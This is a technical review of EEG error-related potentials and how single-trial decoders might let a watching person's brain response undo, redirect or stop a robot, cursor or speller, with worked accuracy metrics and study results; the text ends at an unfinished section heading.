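# Error-related brain potentials as a fast human veto on machine actions

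## What is an error-related potential, and why might it serve as a veto?

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in the voltage on a person's scalp after the person makes a mistake, sees one or learns of one. It lasts less than a second and reaches at most about 15 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt). Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain's electrical activity. Since the early 2000s, engineers have tried to use this response to correct machines. If a computer detected it soon enough, a machine that had just done something wrong could undo the action, change course or stop without the person pressing or saying anything. The ErrP would then be a veto, which here means any signal from a person that stops or reverses an action the machine has already chosen or begun. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga,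 Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews roughly the first decade of these attempts, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from the work it covers.

### What the electrodes pick up

Nerve cells produce two kinds of electrical event, and EEG records the smaller kind, the voltage changes that arise where one cell receives input from another. These last 10 to 20 milliseconds (ms), long enough to overlap and add up. The sum reaches the scalp only because the cells stand parallel to one another, at right angles to the brain's surface, so that their fields reinforce each other. The sharp pulses that cells fire are larger, 70 to 110 thousandths of a volt across the cell's membrane, but they last only about 0.3 ms, so the pulses of neighbouring cells almost never coincide. These figures come from *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*. EEG follows events at the scale of milliseconds,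 but even with many electrodes it locates them only to within 10 to 20 millimetres, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*.

The electrodes also pick up the brain's ongoing rhythms and other unrelated activity. *Explaining event-related fields by a mechanistic model encapsulating the anatomical structure* notes that this activity obscures the response to any single event. The classic remedy is to produce the same event many times, align the recordings to the moment it occurs, and average them. Averaging preserves activity that occurs at the same delay every time, while activity unrelated to the event tends to cancel. If the unrelated activity behaves like random noise with a typical size of σ, an average over *n* events leaves noise of about σ/√*n*.

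Some real numbers show how much this matters. In *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring*, 236 people did a task in which they sometimes pressed a button when they should have held back. In the first 100 ms after such a slip, the voltage at an electrode on the midline of the forehead region averaged −3.67 µV. After a correct press it averaged +1.16 µV. The gap is just under 5 µV. But within one and the same person, the value varied from error to error by 8.25 µV on average. Average 16 errors and the noise falls to about 2 µV, and the gap stands out. With a single error there is little to see. Suppose errors and correct presses were equally common and both varied in a bell-shaped way by about 8.3 µV. Someone judging from that one voltage, with the best possible cut-off, would be right roughly 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. (Some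 of the variation is presumably real differences between one error response and the next, which averaging also hides.)

A veto cannot rely on averaging brain signals over many events, because an error such as a robot dropping a glass happens once. It needs single-trial detection, which means deciding after one event whether an ErrP is present. This is done mostly by combining the signal from many moments and several electrodes. The program that learns to do this is called the decoder.

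### Own errors, bad news and the errors of others

Evidence of an error response dates to the 1960s, when researchers recorded it with electrodes implanted in the brain (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*). Research grew rapidly in the early 1990s, when two groups, one around Michael Falkenstein and one around William Gehring, detected it from outside the skull. Both had people make choices under time pressure. In a typical task of this kind, participants see a row of arrows and press left or right to match the middle one, while the arrows around it sometimes point the other way. People who hurry get some wrong and usually know it at once.

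Around the time of such a slip, the voltage dips over the front and middle of the scalp. This dip, the error-related negativity, peaks about 80 ms after the wrong key press. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) report in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* that it reaches up to 15 µV and is strongest at FCz, an electrode on the midline slightly in front of the crown. A positive wave of up to 10 µV follows further back on the head at around 350 ms, and most researchers associate it with becoming aware of the error. The dip starts about 6 ms before the press, so seeing the outcome can't trigger it. One theory attributes it to a mismatch between the movement command that was sent and the one that should have been. Correct presses also produce a small dip, of up to 5 µV, which is why most published ErrPs are difference waves, the average after errors minus the average after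 correct actions.

People sometimes learn that they made an error only from feedback. Wolfgang Miltner and colleagues asked participants to press a button when they judged that one second had passed, then gave them visual or auditory feedback. Negative feedback produced a similar dip about 250 ms after it was given. Across studies, the delay ranges from 200 to 300 ms. This longer delay may simply be the time needed to perceive and interpret the feedback.

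The brain responds to someone else's mistake after a similar delay, and this response matters more for a veto. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues credit the first evidence to Hein van Schie and his co-workers, who in 2004 sat participants opposite an experimenter doing the arrow task and had them count the experimenter's errors. Although the participants were only watching, their brain signals showed a dip that peaked 252 ms after each wrong response, with a scalp pattern much like the one they produced when they made errors themselves. (Somon and colleagues credit an earlier experiment by Miltner's group, which found a dip at about 230 ms.)

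Machine errors produce a similar response. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe the difference wave that follows when a cursor on a screen steps the wrong way. It has a small positive peak at about 200 ms, a larger negative one at about 250 ms and a still larger positive one at about 320 ms. Somon and colleagues found a slower negative wave between 400 and 550 ms in most of the studies of system errors they reviewed. They relate it to the N400, a wave that follows a word that makes no sense in its sentence or a movement that ends the wrong way.

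That sequence varies between experiments, so it is not a reliable signature. Some experiments in which people watched a robot found only a positive peak at 300 ms and a negative one at 400 ms. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues reviewed the literature and could not identify one waveform for each type of error, even among similar tasks. Part of the variation comes from the person's role. In some experiments the person gives a command and the machine carries out a different one, while in others the person only watches and has no control. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that ErrPs tend to be smaller in people who only watch, which is a drawback for using the signal in supervision.

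de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, allow a direct comparison, because the same 19 people did the arrow task themselves and then watched computer algorithms do it. When a participant erred, the early dip was about 10 µV deeper than after a correct press (−6.82 against +3.23 µV). When an algorithm erred, the difference was about 2 µV (−0.01 against +2.03). The positive wave that came next held up better, at roughly 4 µV for the algorithm's errors against 9 µV for the participant's own. So the part of the response that comes first is also the part that shrinks most when the error belongs to a machine. Nineteen people and one easy task are a thin basis for an exact ratio, though the direction fits what Chavarriaga and colleagues found across studies.

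The signal is usually thought to start in the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain meet, particularly in a region called the anterior cingulate cortex. Van Schie's group modelled the dip after people's own errors as coming from a single point there, which accounted for 97.3% of the scalp pattern. The same point accounted for 92.4% of the pattern after observed errors. These are good fits, but a scalp recording never determines its source uniquely, and brain scans have given mixed results. Somon and colleagues cite one scanning study that found the expected part of the cingulate region active when a machine malfunctioned. In another study they cite, human and machine errors both activated a neighbouring area that helps plan movements, but did not activate the cingulate part. Engineers can mostly ignore this dispute, since a decoder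 needs only a pattern that separates errors from correct actions, wherever it originates.

### A response that needs no command

Most brain-computer interfaces ask the user to do something on purpose. To move a cursor left, for instance, the user imagines moving the left hand, and the computer looks for the resulting brain activity. A passive brain-computer interface reads brain activity that the user doesn't intend as a command. An error-related potential suits a passive interface because it occurs automatically. Users need no training to produce it, and they produce it even if their hands are full or they cannot move them.

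Chavarriaga and colleagues stress that "passive" describes only the signal. The person still has to pay attention, because engagement changes the size of the response, and someone who has stopped following what the robot does will not react to its errors.

The ErrP is appealing as a veto mostly because of when it occurs. A person who stops a machine by hand has to notice the error, decide to act, and move. The ErrP arises somewhere near the beginning of that sequence, so it might reach the machine before the deliberate act does. However, much of this apparent head start is spent recording the signal. A watcher's response peaks at about 250 ms, and decoders have usually used the signal from about 200 to 600 ms after the event.

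Machines can respond to a detected ErrP in different ways, which can place different demands on the signal. The gentlest is to undo a completed action. In an experiment that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, people moved a cursor step by step by imagining movements, and whenever the decoder found an ErrP after a step, the cursor returned to its previous position. Several spelling systems for people with paralysis cancel letters in the same way. Detecting the ErrP half a second late does little harm if the action can be reversed, which is true of typing a letter but not of dropping a glass.

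Redirecting an action under way is harder. De Visser and colleagues describe a robot arm that chose between targets and could switch to the correct one mid-reach when the watching person's EEG indicated an error. The system must detect the error while the arm is still moving. It must also know what to do instead, which an error signal alone doesn't specify. With two targets, ruling one out identifies the correct one, but with ten, nine possibilities remain.

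An ErrP could also be used to stop a machine completely. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) includes a study of an industrial arm that crushed or dropped an object or moved unexpectedly during assembly. The aim was to trigger an emergency stop from the operator's ErrP, but the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards and the signal did not halt the arm live. Stopping requires no knowledge of the better action, so it works in situations that nobody foresaw. But with this use, a false detection interrupts everything, including work that was going well.

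### Counting right and wrong vetoes

An error detector is right when it flags an error or accepts a correct action, and wrong when it misses an error or flags a correct action. Suppose a person watches a robot perform 200 actions, 50 of which are errors. The counts below are invented.

| | Decoder finds an ErrP | Decoder finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot erred | 35 caught errors | 15 missed errors | 50 |
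| Robot acted correctly | 18 false stops | 132 correct actions left alone | 150 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real errors that the decoder flags, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of correct actions that it does not flag, here 132 out of 150, or 88%. Many papers call these sensitivity and specificity. These invented values are close to some real results. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 people steer a robotic arm, cut off their control without warning in 30% of the trials, and reached an average TPR of 70% and TNR of 86.8%.

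Both rates are necessary because a decoder can reach a TPR of 100% by flagging every action, or a TNR of 100% by flagging none. Chance level is the score a decoder would reach with no information from the brain. If it flags actions at random with probability *q*, it catches a share *q* of the errors and leaves alone a share 1 − *q* of the correct actions, so its TPR and TNR add up to 100% whatever *q* is. A decoder has learned something only to the extent that its two rates sum to more than 100%. The invented decoder's rates sum to 158%.

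Papers often report a single accuracy figure, and here some care is necessary. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it depends on the base rate *b*, the share of the machine's actions that are in fact errors:

accuracy = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × TNR

In the table, overall accuracy is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 83.5%. But a decoder that never flagged an error would score 75% on the same 200 actions. Chavarriaga and colleagues put typical accuracy at about 80%, and they note that experiments typically make about 20% of the actions errors, so a decoder that never flagged one would also score 80%. The decoders they describe weren't necessarily useless, since many teams reported TPR and TNR separately and both were well above chance. But an accuracy of 80% can't be interpreted without the base rate of errors or the TPR and TNR. The same is true of the robot studies that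 Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, all done in laboratories, where average accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2% and the robot usually erred in 20% to 35% of trials. Averaging TPR and TNR avoids the problem, because chance is then 50% at any base rate.

A TPR measured on only a few errors is unreliable. A decoder that guesses with even odds will catch 14 or more of 20 errors about 6% of the time, and 14 out of 20 looks like a respectable TPR of 70%. This problem arises in practice because errors are scarce in realistic tasks. In a study by Wang and colleagues, nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated, and they hit a wrong key in 0.42% to 3.58% of keystrokes. The decoder reached a TPR of 68.72% and a TNR of 51.68%. Chavarriaga and colleagues considered the study's results close to chance and, with so few errors to test on, possibly not significant.

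## How does a computer detect the signal after a single event?

To build a decoder, researchers record a person's EEG while a machine makes errors at programmed moments. They label each stretch of the recording "error" or "correct", fit a program that separates the two, and run it on new recordings. Most teams remove the signals caused by eye movements, filter the recording, cut out a window of time, reduce it to a manageable set of numbers, combine those into a score, and compare the score with a threshold.

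In a robot-arm experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, the decoder ran live, with no information about when an error would come. Participants slid their right hand across a table, hidden from view inside a wooden frame, and a robotic arm copied the movement at three times the size. They tried to bring the robot's hand over one of two targets. In the error trials, the computer cut the connection at a random point on the way, and the robot halted and rose by 5 cm. Each person did 360 trials. The researchers trained the decoder on the first 240, 72 of which contained an error, and ran it live on the last 120, 36 of which contained an error. If the decoder detected an ErrP after the halt, the robot's hand moved back down and the person regained control.

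### Cleaning the recording

Lopes-Dias and colleagues recorded 61 EEG channels, 500 times a second, and placed three more electrodes around the eyes. Each eyeball has a steady voltage between its front and back, so a glance or a blink changes the voltage across the front of the head, often by much more than an ErrP does. If people tend to glance at a robot when it does something odd, a decoder could pick up the glance and score well without detecting an error response. The team therefore asked participants to keep their eyes on the target. They also recorded two blocks of deliberate eye movements beforehand, which they used to estimate and subtract the eyes' effect on each channel.

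To check whether an EEG decoder is relying on eye movements, researchers can try to detect errors from the eye channels alone. In *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, Spüler and Niethammer (2015) did this with ten people playing a video game in which the cursor sometimes moved in the wrong direction. A classifier using only the eye channels distinguished these errors from normal play with 50.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 52.5% using only the position of the player's thumbstick and about 65% using the EEG. So most of the information the EEG decoder used came from sources other than the eyes or the thumb.

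Hand movements can be harder to rule out. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had 12 people watch an agent move through a maze and press a button whenever it went against an arrow. They aligned the error recordings to the button press and the correct recordings to the moment the agent reached a junction, when nobody pressed anything. A button press comes with its own brain activity, which the decoder may have used. The difference between the two conditions was strongest over the front and middle of the scalp, as expected of an ErrP, and it wasn't concentrated on one side the way hand-movement activity usually is. The researchers still couldn't exclude a contribution from the press. This is a serious gap for a veto meant to replace the button, because the signal would have to appear without a press.

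The computer then filters the signal. An ErrP is a slow wave, so Lopes-Dias and colleagues kept only frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz (cycles per second). This removes slow drifts in the voltage as well as most muscle activity and interference from the mains.

A filter computes each output value from several input values, and a live system can only use values it has already recorded. Such a filter is called causal, and it delays peaks in the signal. For example, if the voltage makes a brief, symmetrical bump, a running average over the last 100 ms peaks 50 ms after the bump does, because the average is highest when the 100 ms are centred on the bump. When researchers analyse a finished recording, they usually cancel the delay by running the filter forwards and then backwards, but the backward pass uses data from the future, which a live system doesn't have.

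The effect is large enough to change what an ErrP looks like. With a causal filter, the average response to the halting robot had a barely visible dip at 246 ms (−0.71 µV), a positive peak at 354 ms (8.46 µV) and a deep negative wave at 568 ms (−6.98 µV). In a later experiment with nearly the same task, the same laboratory plotted the response of eight able-bodied people with a filter that runs both ways. The main dip then came first, at 176 ms, and the positive peak followed at 334 ms. Lopes-Dias and colleagues attribute the odd order in the first experiment entirely to the filter. (A filter that removes slow drifts also tends to make the signal swing below zero after a positive wave, which may explain part of the late dip.)

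The shift doesn't harm detection if researchers train the decoder on data filtered in the same way, but it delays the result. It also makes many published accuracies hard to compare with live performance. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) warn in *ERP-XTTN* that no live system can reproduce an accuracy obtained with a filter that uses future samples.

### From a window of voltages to one score

Lopes-Dias and colleagues trained their decoder on the signal from 300 to 750 ms after each error. They counted from when the robot started to rise, because that was when the error happened from the participant's point of view. The movement began, on average, 210 ms after the computer logged the error. Correct trials contained no event, so for those they chose an arbitrary moment one second after the start.

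At 500 samples a second, the window holds 225 values from each of 61 channels, or about 13,700 numbers per trial. With only 240 training trials, a program free to weight every number separately could always separate them perfectly by using chance patterns that won't recur. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of combinations, ordered by how much of the variation each one captures. About 140 combinations per person kept 99% of the variation.

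A method called linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then turned these 140 numbers into one score. Let *x* be the list of numbers from one window, *m*₁ the average list for error trials and *m*₀ the average list for correct trials. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together from trial to trial within a class. LDA computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*, with *w* = Σ⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

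The list *w* holds one weight for each number, and the constant *b* sets the point at which the decoder favors neither class. The difference *m*₁ − *m*₀ gives a large weight to numbers that change a lot after errors. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ lowers the weight of numbers that vary a lot regardless of errors and uses some numbers to cancel noise in others.

Two electrodes are enough to show how the cancelling works. Using only the forehead voltage from the previous section, a classifier would get about 61% of single events right. Suppose a second electrode picks up no error response but shares much of the background activity, with a correlation of 0.8. LDA subtracts 0.8 times the second voltage from the first, which removes much of the noise and leaves the error response intact, and accuracy rises to about 69%. A decoder can do the same across 61 electrodes and many moments in time.

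The weak point is Σ, which researchers have to estimate from the training trials. With 140 numbers it has 9,870 distinct entries, and 240 trials are too few to pin them down. Such an estimate errs in a predictable way. It exaggerates the directions in which the data vary most and understates those in which they vary least. The inverse then gives enormous weight to directions that seem almost free of noise only because the sample was small. Shrinkage counters this by mixing the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

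Σ̃ = (1 − λ)Σ + λν*I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix (which corresponds to independent, equally noisy numbers), ν is the average variance, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the decoder uses the estimate unchanged, and at λ = 1 it ignores the noise structure and weights each number in proportion to the difference between the averages. A standard formula sets λ between these extremes, and Σ̃ replaces Σ in the weights. The program converts the score into a probability of "error" with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−score), so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

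Neural networks do several of these steps at once. EEGNet, the small network that many ErrP researchers use as a baseline, first slides short learned patterns along the recording, which act as frequency filters. Its next layer learns how to weight the electrodes for each filter, and a further layer combines the results over time. Training adjusts all the layers together, whereas a pipeline like that of Lopes-Dias and colleagues fixes the filter and the principal components before fitting LDA. EEGNet also averages over neighbouring moments, so a slightly early or late response harms detection less.

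Detecting the signal requires little computing. The decoder that Wyman and Hirshfield ran on three electrodes had 2,017 adjustable values and took 0.18 ms per trial on a laptop processor. Almost all of a decoder's delay comes from waiting for the brain signal.

Gains from more elaborate networks have been moderate. Liu and colleagues extended EEGNet with three parallel branches, an extra training task, and artificial training trials made by recombining pieces of real ones. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.7% when participants had only the visual cue, and from 85.8% to 91.2% when sound and vibration agreed with the cue. They trained and tested each decoder on the same person's data, and the doubt about the button press applies to every version.

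### Thresholds, and how to count a trial

Lopes-Dias and colleagues applied their decoder to a new 450 ms window every 18 ms. They counted a detection only when the probability of "error" exceeded a threshold τ in two consecutive windows, which filters out some momentary spikes. A low τ catches more ErrPs but also produces more false detections. They tried 41 values of τ on each person's training trials, smoothed the TPR and TNR curves, and kept the τ with the largest product of the two. This criterion doesn't account for how often errors occur or how serious a false stop is, and someone who cared more about one kind of mistake would choose a different τ.

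With the personal thresholds in place, the live test gave the TPR of 70.0% and TNR of 86.8% quoted in the previous section. Both figures describe whole trials. A correct trial lasted about two seconds and counted as a true negative only if the decoder detected nothing throughout. An error trial counted as a true positive if the decoder detected nothing before the error and at least one ErrP after it. An error trial could therefore fail because the decoder missed the response or because it raised a false alarm before the robot halted.

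A guessing decoder's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) need not add up to 100% under these rules, because error trials and correct trials leave different amounts of time for a chance detection. The researchers therefore estimated chance level by shuffling the "error" and "correct" labels, training on the shuffled data and scoring the result in the same way. On the training trials, the real decoder's TPR and TNR were both clearly above this level for almost all thresholds.

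When setting the thresholds, the researchers accepted a detection only within 1.5 seconds of the error, but in the live test they accepted one at any later point in the trial. They did this to allow for secondary ErrPs, which people produce when they see that the machine has misread their first reaction. An earlier experiment with a Baxter robot had reported these signals. Trials in which the robot stayed frozen lasted six seconds, so some late detections may have been due to chance. Still, every participant's detections clustered mainly within one second of the error. Some people had a smaller second cluster, which could reflect secondary ErrPs or the brain's response to the robot moving again.

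Participants never found out about false detections. If the decoder flagged an ErrP during a correct trial, the computer recorded it but the robot carried on, because the researchers didn't want to interrupt the experiment. At a TNR of 86.8%, about 11 of each person's 84 correct trials in the live part contained a false detection, and a real veto would have halted the robot in those trials. The researchers later suggested that people who get many false detections might lose interest or start to disregard the machine's reactions, and that this could change their ErrPs. The 70% and 86.8% rates were therefore measured in people who had no reason to distrust the system.

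### Errors that can come at any moment

A speller shows its chosen letter at a known time, so a decoder needs to examine only one window of brain signal per letter, which is called time-locked detection. Omedes, Iturrate and Montesano (2014), in *Asynchronous detection of error potentials*, noted that existing ErrP systems all relied on such a known event. A robot in continuous motion doesn't provide one, so they trained a decoder to classify a sliding window without pause, which is called asynchronous detection.

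This is harder partly because there are more chances to be wrong. In a two-second trial, the decoder of Lopes-Dias and colleagues made about 110 classifications, and two wrong ones in a row were enough to spoil the trial. Alignment is also a problem, because the training windows all began exactly 300 ms after an error, but only one of the sliding windows does. If the same wave arrives 50 ms late, the input to a classifier that uses voltages is quite different. The decoder also has to reject other brain activity that occurs while a person steers or watches a robot, including activity that never appeared in the training windows.

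In 2018, the same laboratory in Graz, Austria, had measured how much accuracy a decoder loses when it has to search for the signal. Fifteen people steered a cursor towards a target with a joystick, and in 30% of trials they lost control and the cursor veered sideways. When the decoder received only the window that followed the loss of control, it reached a true positive rate (TPR) of 81.8% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 96.4%. When it had to search through the later part of each trial, the TPR fell to 64.9% and the TNR to 84.0%. The laboratory analysed the recordings afterwards, using a filter that ran both forwards and backwards in time and leaving out some noisy trials.

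Part of the fall in TNR comes from the stricter way of counting. If a decoder correctly rejects 96.4% of single windows and has five independent chances of a false detection in each trial, it will complete roughly 0.964⁵, or 83%, of trials without one, which is close to the 84.0% in the experiment. The agreement may be partly luck, because overlapping windows aren't independent. But it suggests that running a decoder for longer can lower the TNR this far even if the decoder gets no worse at classifying single windows.

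The person watching can also find it hard to tell when an error began. In half of the blocks of the 2018 experiment, the cursor jittered, which masked the moment when control was lost. The response to these masked errors came about 28 ms later on average, and its peaks were smaller. The researchers suggested that people may have noticed the error at a different moment each time, which blurs the average, or that the jitter may have left them with weaker evidence that anything was wrong. The delay was small enough that one decoder could handle both masked and unmasked errors.

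The brain's response is harder to detect when a robot drifts slowly towards the wrong object. Jason Omedes and his co-workers compared sudden and gradual errors in people who only watched. Judging by the Graz researchers' comparison, the responses to gradual errors were far less closely tied to the start of the error than the responses to the jittering cursor. A decoder that expects a wave of a fixed shape at a fixed delay would therefore have difficulty detecting them.

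Detection can be much less accurate in a busier task, such as Spüler and Niethammer's video game. Players steered a cursor around falling blocks. Every five to eight seconds, the cursor veered 45°, 90° or 180° from the intended direction for two seconds. Players also sometimes hit a block. With a known starting time and equal numbers of error and error-free segments, the decoder detected the wrong direction with about 65% accuracy and the collisions with about 75%. The researchers suspect that the game's workload weakened the responses, since brain potentials of this kind tend to be smaller under heavier workload.

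For asynchronous detection, the area under the curve (AUC) averaged 0.692 for wrong-direction errors and 0.657 for collisions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen window with an error gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a threshold of 0.8, the decoder flagged 44.2% of the seconds in which the cursor was going the wrong way and left alone 75.1% of the seconds without an error. For collisions, which were rarer, it flagged only 8.7% of the seconds with a collision and left alone 96.1% of the seconds without an error.

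Detecting the signal without a known starting time required a different method. With a known starting time, voltages and frequency content worked about equally well, and the best window ran from 200 to 900 ms after the error. Without one, frequency content alone worked much better, as did a shorter window, from 100 to 500 ms. This makes sense because the strength of a slow rhythm within a window changes little if the wave starts 50 ms early or late, while the voltage at a given moment may change completely. The choice isn't settled, though, since the Graz group reported comparable results from voltages alone.

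Spüler and Niethammer also tried to read the size of the error from the EEG, but they couldn't tell a 45° deviation from a 180° one better than chance. Their decoder did separate wrong directions from collisions with about 75% accuracy, partly because players could see a collision coming and their response began about when it happened.

One asynchronous result is much higher, but it depends on which part of the task the researchers scored. In *Asynchronous classification of error-related potentials in human-robot interaction*, Kim, Maurus and colleagues had nine people listen to a simulated robot announce which tool it would point to and then watch it point, sometimes to the wrong one. The decoder classified a window every 50 ms, and the average of TPR and TNR was 91%. Each episode lasted 15 seconds, but the score counted only windows that ended within one two-second period, when the arm's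 direction was already unambiguous. False detections at other times did not affect the score, although the researchers name false detections over long tasks as the main difficulty. They tested each person on only 54 episodes.

The team's more useful finding may be that people differed in when they made up their minds. Some could judge the robot from the first movement of its arm, while others may have waited for the hand to point. The best time windows for training also varied between people, but the team used the same windows for everyone to keep the comparison fair. Individual results ranged from 80% to 97%.

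### People the decoder has never met

Most decoders need a calibration session in which the person produces enough ErrPs to train on. In the 2018 cursor experiment, recording the training data took about 50 minutes. A system that also reads other commands from the EEG may need a session for each. A decoder trained on other people would avoid calibration if their ErrPs were similar enough to the user's.

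Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) tested this live with the robot arm in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants*. They built a single decoder from the pooled training trials of the 15 earlier participants (3,534 trials after removing outliers) and never retrained it. Sixteen new people then used it, including eight who had a spinal cord injury in the neck or upper back but could still move an arm. People with such injuries are among the most likely users of brain-controlled devices, but researchers have seldom tested ErrP decoders on them.

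The decoder worked from the first trial, but poorly for many participants. The able-bodied group averaged a TPR of 56.4% and a TNR of 77.9%, and the group with injuries averaged 46.9% and 71.9%. A TPR below 50% can still be above chance under this way of counting, and by the shuffled-label test 11 of the 16 people were above it, seven able-bodied and four with injuries. The other four people with injuries showed no clear ErrP. The researchers doubt that the injury was the cause, since the four who scored above chance had responses like those of the able-bodied group. They mention depression, anxiety and age as possible influences, but measured only age.

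Much of the loss came from false alarms. If detections before the robot halted are ignored, the decoder detected an ErrP within 1.5 seconds in 71.1% of error trials for the able-bodied group and 67.2% for the group with injuries. So in roughly 15% to 20% of error trials, the decoder responded to the error but had already raised a false alarm. During correct trials, the share of one-second stretches with a false detection ranged from 2.3% for the best participant to 36.6% for the worst, and averaged around one in six.

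The researchers afterwards trained personal decoders on each person's own data and got 71.5% and 86.1% for the able-bodied group, and 55.0% and 77.9% for the group with injuries. These figures somewhat overstate how well the personal decoders worked, because the researchers chose each person's threshold after seeing which worked best, and they used a different set of trials. Three of the five people at chance with the shared decoder remained at chance with their own, so the obstacle for them was the signal.

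The shared decoder also needed some calibration. During the first three blocks, the researchers adjusted each person's threshold, which required knowing which trials contained errors. They suggest that outside the laboratory, a new user would first do one short block with nine programmed errors. This would take under five minutes, still far less than 50.

Newer tests on people outside the training data are more encouraging, although they cover only time-locked detection. Wyman and Hirshfield tested each person in a dataset with decoders trained only on the other people's data. They used a causal filter and only three midline electrodes. On two public ErrP datasets, with 11 and 6 people, EEGNet reached average AUCs of 0.858 and 0.792, against 0.5 for chance. If the scores for errors and correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to a TPR and TNR of about 78% each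 on the first dataset and about 72% each on the second. AUC varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both datasets.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. A much larger network, with about 560,000 parameters, scored 0.852 and 0.787 on the two datasets, and an established method without a neural network scored 0.837 and 0.785. Scores differed far more between datasets than between methods, which suggests that the task, the recording and the people now matter more than the classifier, at least for time-locked ErrPs.

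Wyman and Hirshfield also found that the correct actions their decoder wrongly flagged had, on average, produced waveforms much like a real ErrP, only smaller. They take this as a sign that the mistakes have a physiological explanation. But noise could produce the same pattern, because a decoder that scores resemblance to an ErrP will also flag random noise that happens to have the right shape. A better classifier won't remove these false stops if people really do produce small ErrPs in response to some correct actions. If noise is responsible, more electrodes or more training data might remove them, and all the decoders in the same tests did improve when they used every available electrode.

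## Has the signal stopped or corrected a real machine?

Researchers have used ErrPs to undo cursor movements, delete letters from a speller, and stop a robotic arm or switch it to a different object, each time while the person was still watching. These were laboratory studies, and the researchers usually programmed the robots' mistakes. The benefit was clearest when the machine was often wrong and a false detection did little harm.

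### Undoing a step or a letter

Engineers first tried the method on brain-computer interfaces, which misread their users so often that even an unreliable check could help. In 2000, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported that four healthy people steering a cursor with their brain rhythms produced ErrPs at the end of failed trials. In 2005, Pierre Ferrez and José del R. Millán published a first paper on detecting such errors automatically. They later recorded five people watching a cursor move towards a target in steps. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, a decoder separated wrong steps from correct ones with about 80% accuracy, although the computer simulated the interface's commands to keep its performance constant.

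In Ferrez and Millán's 2008 experiment with two people, mentioned earlier, the cursor went back a step whenever the live decoder detected an ErrP. The share of wrong steps fell from about 30% to under 9%, and users conveyed information to the computer three times as fast.

These numbers are consistent if the decoder was right 80% of the time for both wrong and correct steps. Out of 100 steps, 30 were wrong and 70 were correct. The decoder would have undone 24 of the wrong steps and 14 of the correct ones, leaving 62 steps, of which 6, or just under 10%, were wrong.

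More than a third of the steps came to nothing, yet users still got more across. When a choice between two equally likely options comes out wrong with probability *e*, it conveys

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits of information. At an error rate of 30%, this is 0.12 bits per step. At 9.7% it is 0.54 bits, and averaging over all 100 steps, including the 38 undone ones, still gives 0.34 bits, about 2.8 times as much as before. The trade paid off because so many steps were wrong to begin with. If only 5% had been wrong, the same decoder would have undone 19 correct steps to remove 4 wrong ones, and the information per step would have fallen slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69 bits.

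Two people is a very small sample, but in a similar experiment by Kreilinger and colleagues with 13 healthy people, live correction also raised accuracy, from about 70% to 80%. Artusi and colleagues simulated the correction on recordings from six people who imagined bending an arm slowly or quickly. Throwing out every result that was followed by an ErrP would have cut the error rate from 26% to 14%, but it would also have discarded 20% of the attempts. Those averages imply that the decoder caught somewhat more than half of the wrong results and discarded only about 7% of the right ones. A decoder that misses many errors can therefore still be useful if it rarely rejects correct results.

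Spellers offer a similar test with a more practical task. In the kind researchers have mostly used, symbols on a screen flash in turn while the user attends to the one they want. The flash of that symbol is rare and relevant, so it produces a positive brain wave called the P300, and the computer selects the symbol that seems to have produced the wave. If the program detects an ErrP after displaying its selection, it deletes the symbol or replaces it with the second most probable one.

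An early study by Dal Seno and colleagues found little or no improvement in two people. Schmidt and colleagues later tested 12 healthy people, whose writing speed rose by 40% on average. Spüler and colleagues included six people with severe motor disabilities, five of them with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The six gained 0.37 bits per trial, compared with 0.73 for eight able-bodied people of similar age and 0.44 for nine younger ones. The participants with ALS had ErrPs much like those of healthy people, which is encouraging because people with ALS are among a speller's intended users.

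Both Schmidt's and Spüler's groups found that people gained less from the correction if their speller was already accurate. A simple model shows why. Suppose the speller picks the intended symbol with probability *p*, and a wrong letter costs one extra selection, the backspace. Then the average progress per selection is *p* − (1 − *p*) letters. Automatic deletion changes this to

*p* × TNR − (1 − *p*)(1 − TPR)

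because falsely deleted letters earn nothing and caught errors no longer need a backspace. Deletion therefore helps only if (1 − *p*) × TPR is larger than *p* × (1 − TNR). With both rates at 80%, a speller that is right 70% of the time speeds up from 0.40 to 0.50 letters per selection. One that is right 90% of the time slows down from 0.80 to 0.70.

Perrin and colleagues found the opposite in 16 healthy people, among whom the better spellers gained more. This doesn't contradict the model, because the better spellers also had a slightly higher TNR. A high TNR matters most when *p* is high, since there are more correct letters to delete by mistake. Perhaps people who attend well, or whose EEG is cleaner, do better on both signals.

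### Switching a robot's choice

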